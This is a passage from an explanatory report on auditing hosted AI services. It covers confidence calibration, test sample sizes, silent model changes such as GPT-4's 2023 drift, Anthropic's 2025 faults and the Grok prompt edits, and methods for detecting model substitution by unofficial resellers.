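where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service gives 60 answers an average score of 0.95 and gets 51 right (85%), and gives 40 answers an average score of 0.60 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The service is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, which the single number does not show.

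Checking a risk score means comparing the predicted risk with the share of people who went on to have the outcome. Dutta and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 for the revised sepsis model under the definition used in training. Only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so the typical gap between predicted and actual risk was larger than the average risk. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have an ECE of zero but be useless, so calibration has to be read together with a measure of ranking such as the AUROC.

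Dutta and colleagues judged the sepsis model's calibration to be relatively poor. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and at least half of the alarms were false at every threshold. The scores could still rank patients by risk, but a doctor who read them as percentages would have been far too worried about most patients with high scores.

Scores that are well calibrated on the provider's data can also be badly calibrated on the user's. In the base-rate example, 82% of the service's alarms were right at a prevalence of 20%, but only 27% were right at a prevalence of 2%. If the provider had measured the first figure and attached a score of 0.82 to every alarm, that score would be far too high for a user whose prevalence is 2%. A user with enough checked cases can correct the scores with a local conversion table, which might show, for instance, that answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 have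 been right 60% of the time.

### The default threshold in Amazon's face recognition

Many users never change a service's default threshold. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's hosted face-recognition service, on its default settings. The ACLU compared photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots for $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%, to people who had been arrested.

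The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, a small number, but if a member's race did not affect the risk of a false match, 11 or more out of 28 would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

By default, Rekognition reported a match when two photographs had a "similarity" score of at least 80% (The Washington Times, 2018). Amazon replied that the ACLU should have raised this threshold. Connecticut Public (2018) quoted a spokeswoman who called 80% "an acceptable threshold for photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. Amazon told Courthouse News that it recommended 95%.

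The ACLU of Northern California answered that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using Rekognition for and set the same default threshold of 80% for everyone. It added that Amazon's own website showed an 80% threshold in an example of verifying users by their faces.

Amazon was right that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches. It would also have missed more true matches, which the ACLU's test was not designed to count. Customers who kept the default accepted Amazon's balance between these two errors. Even an excellent model can have an unsuitable default, and by Amazon's own account this one was wrong for identifying people.

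All 28 matches reported in the test were wrong, so a similarity of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs are of the same person. Rekognition compared 535 faces with 25,000 mugshots, which is about 13.4 million comparisons, and made roughly one false match for every 480,000. That rate is very low, but each member's face was compared with 25,000 others. If the rate stayed the same and the comparisons were independent, a database ten times as large would produce a false match for about 40% of members. Police forces that search large databases therefore need a much stricter threshold than a company checking one face against one photograph on file.

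### How many cases does a local test need?

Suppose a user draws *n* cases at random from its own work, checks the service's answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without an error, the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. After 30 such cases, the bound is about 10%. If the user finds 6 errors in 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

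The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that the errors are independent, and that the answers used to check the service are correct. A sample of the 300 neatest records, or the 300 most recent ones from a single branch, is not random. If the sample contains near-identical documents, the errors are not independent, because the service will probably get those documents all right or all wrong. The bound applies only to the version of the service that the user tested.

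Finding no errors in the whole sample is much weaker evidence about the groups within it. If 30 of the 300 cases come from a minority group, that group's error rate could still be nearly 10%. To show that it is below 1%, a user would need about 300 error-free cases from that group. Testing for rare but serious harms soon requires an impractical number of cases. A user would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous answer to show that the service gives one less than once in 10,000 cases.

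Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If 2% of cases have a condition, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six of them. Even if the service catches all six, it could still be missing up to 39% of such cases. (This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for a sample this small.) Ruling out a miss rate above 10% takes about 30 cases with the condition, and finding them by random sampling would mean checking about 1,500 cases.

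The user can save money by testing the service separately on known cases of the condition, chosen from old records, and on a random sample of cases without it. The first set gives the sensitivity and the second gives the specificity. The user can then work out what share of alarms will be right from the formula above, using the real local prevalence. Counting the correct alarms in the combined set would overstate that share, because the set contains far too many cases of the condition.

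## Will the service give the same answer tomorrow?

The service may give a different answer tomorrow. The provider can change it at any time without announcing the change, and the user may notice nothing except some odd answers. Any earlier accuracy results then apply to a version that no longer exists. Even an unchanged service can answer the same request differently.

### Causes of change

The answers from an endpoint can change for several reasons:

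- The provider retrains the model on new data or replaces it with another.
- The provider adds a safety filter or tightens an old one, and the service starts refusing requests that it used to answer.
- Someone edits the system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions). This takes minutes and needs no retraining.
- The provider compresses the model to save money, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. If the provider still advertises the original, this becomes a form of model substitution.
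- The hardware or software that runs the model changes or develops a fault.

Some providers might switch to a lighter model at busy times, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Identical requests can also get different answers when nothing has changed. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a number *z*ᵢ, and the service turns these numbers into probabilities:

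P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the temperature. The service then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with *z* values of 2 and 1, the service picks the one with the higher value 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, it takes the token with the highest *z* value.

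Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but the *z* values still fluctuate slightly. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the values vary with what else is in the batch and which chip does the work. If two tokens have nearly equal values, a tiny difference can change the next word and therefore everything that follows it.

A version name rules out only some of the reasons a service's answers might change. Anthropic, for example, promises that the model behind each of its identifiers stays the same. But the systems that run a model can change while its weights stay fixed, and in 2025 faults in those systems made some of Anthropic's models give worse answers under the same names.

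### How often ready-made services changed

Between 2020 and 2022, Chen, Jin and colleagues (*HAPI*, 2022) sent the same recordings, reviews and pictures to commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other providers. They collected 1,761,417 predictions across 63 combinations of service and dataset. Performance changed in more than 60% of those combinations.

Many of these shifts were small. Of the 36 pairs in which the service had to choose a single label for each input, 20 changed in accuracy at some point, one of them by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, counted only changes of more than one percentage point between 2020 and 2021, and found them in 12 of 36 pairs. Speech recognition changed most. The accuracy of Google's and Baidu's sentiment services stayed the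 same on every dataset in all three years.

A service can also get worse and then recover. On a set of 30,000 spoken digits, IBM's speech service was 98.3% accurate in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022. Accuracy fell in 2021 partly because the service transcribed "four" as "five" more often. A customer who tested it only in 2020 and 2022 would have missed the drop.

Accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. *HAPI* therefore reports prediction overlap, which is the share of inputs that get the same answer on both dates:

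prediction overlap = inputs with the same answer on both dates / all inputs.

On a different set of 2,000 spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's service rose from 74.7% in 2020 to 78.0% in 2021. (The paper's text rounds this up to 4 points.) The service gave the same answer in both years for 79.4% of the digits, so 412 answers changed, for a net gain of only 66 correct answers. If every change was between a right answer and a wrong one, 239 answers became right and 173 became wrong. There may have been fewer than 173 new errors, because some answers could have changed from one wrong digit to another.

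About 10% of the answers from Amazon's sentiment service on 25,000 film reviews changed, while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Because there were only two possible labels, every changed answer was either a new error or a new correction, so roughly 1,375 reviews went from right to wrong and 1,125 from wrong to right. A firm that had checked the service's answers on particular reviews could no longer rely on those checks.

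### When the confidence scores move

Confidence scores can change even when the answers do not. Chen and colleagues measured this by averaging the change in score across inputs whose answer stayed the same. For Microsoft's speech service on the 2,000 digits, these scores rose by an average of 31.7 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, while the service's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%.

This could break a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a firm has someone check every recording that scores below 0.60. The table applies Microsoft's accuracy figures to 1,000 recordings. The scores and the share of errors among low-scoring recordings are invented, and for simplicity every score rises by the same amount.

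| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 400 at 0.50, 600 at 0.65 | 400 at 0.82, 600 at 0.97 |
| Recordings a person checks | 400 | 0 |
| Errors the service makes | 173 | 189 |
| Errors the person catches | 120 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 53 | 189 |

The service makes only 16 more errors, but more than three times as many get through. The firm's reviewers run out of work, which the firm could easily mistake for an improvement in the service. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 would send the same 400 recordings to the reviewers again, but the firm would first have to discover that the scores had changed. The change would also make a calibration table from 2020 out of date.

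Google's speech service was more accurate in 2022 than in 2020 on all four datasets, but its confidence scores tended to fall. A customer who paid people to check every answer scoring below a fixed cut-off would have paid for more checks even though the answers had improved. Everypixel, which labels the objects in pictures, gave higher confidence scores on all three datasets while its accuracy fell, by more than 20% on one of them. The researchers think an update probably removed labels with low scores, some of which were correct.

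### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deteriorated since its release that spring. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered the versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study measured the difference between two named versions and did not catch a silent change. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

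| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code: ran as returned and passed the tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed: passed | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several facts from Wikipedia: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

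GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), sharply criticized the first version of the paper, which tested fewer tasks, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* because all 500 numbers in its prime-number test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither model version was checking whether the numbers were prime, so a change in how the model guessed had looked like a collapse in its mathematical ability.

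Their broader point was that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing capability. A language model gets its capabilities mostly from its long initial training, which is too expensive to repeat. Its behaviour, or how it responds to a particular prompt, depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper stage of training that providers repeat regularly. After fine-tuning, a model may still be able to do a task but need a different prompt.

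The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's score still fell sharply, but most of the composites were easy to identify. The researchers drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but 84% is poor evidence that it could test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every composite with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

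The coding results support the reply more clearly. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code that stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed them, the June version solved more problems than the March one. A program that ran the June output automatically would have failed nine times in ten, even though a programmer who copied out only the code would have found the new version better.

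So the study did not show that GPT-4 had lost any capability, but users still had a real problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can damage a customer's product as much as a loss of capability can. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, similarly complained in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that users begin to trust one kind of behaviour, and then it changes without their knowing.

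The study also measured how much GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey varied within a single version. When given the same questions twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, so most of that change was due to the different version rather than ordinary variation.

### Anthropic's three faults

In September 2025 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of faults in its own service. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), all three were in the systems that run its Claude models:

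- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and at the peak, in one hour on August 31, it affected 16%.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
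- Also from August 25, new code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. The service sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, and Anthropic removed it because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause.

The first fault affected users very unevenly. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault was active had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. On Amazon's platform the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's less than 0.0004%. One customer could therefore have had repeated problems while another, using the same model through a different company, noticed none.

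Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On September 12, Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place.

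Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check this, but the technical detail in its account makes accidental faults a believable explanation. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes even with full access to its own systems, so a customer with black-box access would have had little chance of identifying them.

### The edits to Grok's instructions

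Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

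The person who made the edit bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident in 2025, which xAI blamed on a bad update.

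All three incidents involved the version of Grok on X, so developers who used the model in their own products were not necessarily affected. The incidents still show how quickly someone can change a service's answers without changing the model. A published prompt helps outsiders spot a suspicious edit, but only if the service is running that prompt.

### Running the same questions again

The simplest way to detect a change is to repeatedly send the service a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs with known correct answers. Running the set at least twice on the first day shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

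Suppose a firm runs 300 reference questions twice on the first day, and 9 answers differ between the runs. A month later, 30 answers differ from the original ones. If ordinary variation changes about 9 answers, a run would rarely produce more than about 15 differences, so the service has probably changed. If 18 of the 30 answers are newly wrong, 6 are newly right and 6 have gone from one wrong answer to another, accuracy has fallen by 4 percentage points. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time if new errors and new corrections were equally likely.

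Sending the same inputs to the older services again was cheap. During the *HAPI* study, Google charged $60 for 10,000 speech requests, so resending all 2,000 recordings of digits would have cost $12. The cost grows with larger sets and more services, and Chen and colleagues designed a method to reduce it. They sort the inputs by correct answer and estimated difficulty, then send more from the groups where the service's answers vary most. This method estimated how the errors had shifted as well as random sampling did, with up to 90% fewer requests.

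*ChatLog* (2023) applied the same idea to ChatGPT, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Their own much larger figures therefore depended partly on the tasks they chose. A user's reference set should be drawn from the kind of work they do, because a general benchmark may miss changes that affect that work or detect changes that don't.

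A reference set can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a run of 300 independent questions would have included two or three misrouted ones, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

### Detecting a change from one token

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check for services that return log probabilities:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
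2. Repeat the request to collect *N* replies, and collect another *N* later. The researchers used 10 of each in their laboratory tests.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the difference between each token's two averages, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
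5. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Do this many times and count how often the random S is at least as large as the real one.

The last step is called a permutation test. If the service hasn't changed, the order of the replies doesn't matter, so random splits will often give an S as large as the real one. In an invented example, one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.90 and another's from −1.80 to −1.20. The differences are 0.40 and 0.60, so S is 0.50. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.50 or more, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

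A single token is enough to detect a change to a model because most changes alter nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities on every input. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, none confirmed, on 29 endpoints, or a little under one a year for each endpoint. Of the companies they contacted about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not respond, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

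Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints in the study served such models. The 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran showed no changes. The open-weight results still show that public, fixed weights do not guarantee stable answers when another company runs the model.

The method cannot identify the cause of a change or show whether the answers got worse. It also requires the provider to return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not.

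### Detecting a change from words alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, most inputs produce the same first word every time, and a slight change in the model usually doesn't affect that word. But on a few inputs, called border inputs, two or more words are nearly tied as the most likely first word, so the service returns sometimes one and sometimes another. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the same word comes back every time.

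The user finds border inputs by sending many very short messages three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. The user then sends each border input 50 times and records how often each word appears in the replies. To check for a change later, the user sends each input three more times and compares the replies with that record.

One border input is not enough to show that the service has changed. If two words are equally likely, three replies will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even when nothing has changed. With five independent border inputs, the chance that every input gets three identical replies is about 1 in 1,000.

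The researchers found border inputs on roughly three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. A customer who had not read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model by name without knowing that the responses came from another.

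The table compares the two papers' estimates of the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The reference set is 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Check | What the service must return | What the user learns | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | An answer | Whether answers changed, and whether they got better or worse | $332 |
| Border inputs | The first word | Whether something changed | $2.20 |
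| Log probabilities | One token and its log probabilities | Whether something changed | $0.14 |

The cheap methods matter most to someone who monitors hundreds of endpoints. A firm that depends on one or two could run the same reference set once a day for about $14 a year, though questions that need long answers would cost more. It could also use a cheap check and run its reference set whenever that check detects a change.

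### When the old version disappears

Eventually the provider withdraws a version, and nobody outside the company can then run it to compare it with the new one. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and so forced developers to update regularly. Published retirement dates give customers more time to prepare, but customers still have to test the replacement on their own work before the old version is withdrawn. After that, they can compare the replacement only with saved answers.

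Researchers also cannot repeat experiments on a service once its provider has withdrawn it. Google and Microsoft, for example, have closed the services that Yao and colleagues tested for their 2017 study.

Saved answers are a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read GPT-4's working on the prime numbers. They found that it would list a number's possible factors and then call the number prime without trying any of them. A firm that may have to explain a decision years later can likewise keep the input, the full answer, any confidence score, the exact model name and the date.

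## Is the answer coming from the model that was advertised?

A customer who saves the model name with each answer has recorded only what the provider claimed. A provider can save money by charging for an expensive model and answering with a cheaper one under the same name, a practice called model substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices as $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, with the same twentyfold gap for input. A reseller that charges its customers for Sol but sends one request in ten to Luna cuts its OpenAI bill by about 9.5%.

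A single answer rarely shows which model produced it, because cheap models get many things right. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on difficult science questions and Qwen scored 42.9%, but on problems from a mathematics competition they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. A customer who never asked for hard mathematics might not notice if Qwen replaced GPT-4o-mini.

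### Routing that the provider discloses

If a provider tells the customer that it passes requests to another model, that is not substitution in this sense. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 at launch, and Together AI noted in its changelog that it redirected Mistral requests. Routers such as Vercel's are a different case, because the companies they use all claim to run the same model.

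Disclosure helps more in a launch announcement, which reaches most customers, than in a changelog, which reaches only those who read it. But a general notice doesn't identify which answers came from the other model, so a firm that tests Fable 5 on records that involve the diverted topics may be measuring Opus 4.8 on some of them.

Researchers disagree about whether serving a compressed model counts as substitution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, treat a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, as a substitute for the advertised model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept 8-bit weights as honest service but put endpoints that use 4 bits in a separate class. A provider can reasonably claim that a compressed copy is still the same model, but a customer who chose the model for its published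 scores may not get the performance those scores describe.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and many researchers elsewhere find official prices high. Unofficial resellers serve both groups. Zhang and colleagues call these resellers shadow APIs, which they define as services that sell access to proprietary models through their own accounts, get around the makers' regional limits and do not document where requests go. The definition excludes routers that publish their routes and cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure, so the results below are not evidence about either.

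The researchers first examined the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language-model services, 21 sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched other public code for the same addresses and found 17 resellers, which 187 papers had used. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four resellers had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

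Between September and December 2025 they tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H. They checked eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends questions designed to bring out differences between models and finds the model in its library with the most similar replies. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

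| Advertised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier version of DeepSeek's model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
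| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |

A wish to save money would explain the first four rows. The last three are harder to explain that way, because the closest match is a larger or newer model than the one advertised. Some of these may be unannounced upgrades or mistakes by the tool.

LLMmap's match of two GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, the most striking result in the table, is also doubtful. On the competition mathematics, these endpoints, from services A and E, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have failed nearly all of those problems, as Qwen2.5-7B did. LLMmap names the nearest model in its library, however distant, and it put the two endpoints at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4-9B. The official GPT-5 endpoint was 13.1 from its own entry. The two endpoints probably differed from the official one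 in some way, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

LLMmap's errors are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. When the researchers tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false mismatch. But the test included only three honest set-ups, and real resellers may add hidden instructions that change the replies.

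### The right model with the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest drop in accuracy, even though the identity check, LLMmap, identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash on all three resellers. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, it scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each reseller. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

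Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the genuine model but reduced how much it could reason before answering, which would save money. They also mention wrong settings, shortened inputs and altered prompts as possible causes. The three services' answers matched the official ones on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions, so the cause may well be the same for all three. They might have bought access from the same supplier, or used software with the same fault. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source packages for reselling access, mostly one program and its offshoot.

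Some endpoints did well, and Service E scored on average only 2.64 points below the official services on the science and mathematics questions. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no link between what a reseller charged and how much accuracy it lost. They conclude that this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. That conclusion is too strong for 24 endpoints at three companies, but the data give customers no reason to pay more.

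The researchers caution that a difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but does not show why. A match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, or show that the reseller meant to deceive anyone. The measurements also do not extend to the other 14 services.

Papers that relied on these resellers may still have drawn wrong conclusions about a named model. In one test of how well models resist attempts to obtain harmful answers, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a researcher using a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was.

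### How an identity test works

LLMmap tries to name the model behind an endpoint. A second approach, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin named model equality testing, tries to establish only whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted copy of the advertised model. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times, because even an honest endpoint varies its answers, and compares the two collections of replies. The usual measure of difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

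D = (average similarity of two replies from the endpoint) + (average similarity of two replies from the trusted copy) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each).

Suppose the prompt is "choose 3 or 7", and the trusted copy picks 7 in 60% of its replies while the endpoint picks 7 in 40%. Two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. Two replies from the trusted copy are the same with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the probability for two replies from the endpoint is also 0.52. One reply from each is the same with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. D is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. If the two sources were identical, D would be zero. The test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin scores the similarity of whole passages by comparing them position by position.

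Chance will make D differ a little from zero in any sample. The tester can use the permutation test described earlier to find how large D would get by chance.

Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider. Its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one, which depends on how much the provider substitutes and how many requests the tester sends. A stricter threshold lowers both numbers, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a test is good.

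As with medical alarms, the share of flags that are false depends on how common the problem is. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints substitute another model, a test with a power of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 5% will flag 70 of them, along with 45 of the 900 that serve the advertised model. Nearly two in five flags would be false.

### Honest providers that fail the test

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Irena Gao and her co-authors applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. But a flag means only that the replies differ from those of the trusted copy, and an honest provider can easily cause a difference by putting its own instructions before the user's text.

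Wang and colleagues measured how often tests raise a false alarm when the prompt has changed but the model has not. They took five small open-weight models with unchanged weights and added a system prompt of a single space, one short sentence or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. In these 15 trials, model equality testing raised 10 false alarms and the test by Zhu and colleagues raised 8. The single space alone made model equality testing reject three of the five models. Such additions are common in practice. The researchers checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, and the reported token counts showed that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format.

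Their own test raised one false alarm in the 15 trials. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. A hidden prompt often changes a model's wording but seldom its choice of tool. Of nine real endpoints, this test accepted seven and model equality testing accepted one, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

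Even without hidden prompts, two providers that honestly serve the same model may give measurably different replies. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared the same open-weight model at different providers and told the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and to the low-level software that does the calculations. Nearly every provider will fail a test that requires identical behaviour.

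### Testing against a range of honest settings

Mei and colleagues, who work at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, published a test in October 2026 that allows for this. It compares an endpoint with a range of honest ways to run the advertised model. The tester needs a copy of the model, so the test works only for open-weight models, but the endpoint has to return nothing except text. It has three steps:

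1. Feed each reply from the endpoint into the trusted copy and work out how surprising the copy finds it. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy gave it. The reply's score is *z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(variance of the surprisal).
2. Find the one temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to as near zero as possible, and use the scores at that temperature.
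3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

For example, if a reply has a total surprisal of 67 and the copy gives an expected surprisal of 40 with a variance of 81, the reply's score is (67 − 40)/√81 = 3. The second step works because a legitimate change of settings tends to make every reply slightly more or less surprising, and adjusting the temperature cancels most of that change. A substitute model answers only some requests, so its unusual replies still stand out after the adjustment.

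To decide how many are too many, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 different settings and simulated honest audits for each. They found the count that only 5% of audits exceeded under each setting, then used the highest of these counts as the threshold. Leaving out a legitimate setting can cause the test to flag honest providers. For example, some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. If the range had left out those settings, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits instead of 3.5%.

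The researchers checked 26 honest endpoints serving two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To simulate a provider that replaced 10% of its answers, they mixed replies from other models with genuine ones, trying 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and type of request. With 200 requests, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of the combinations. The table gives some of the results. Short replies had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

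| Advertised model | Replies | Substitute for 10% of answers | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
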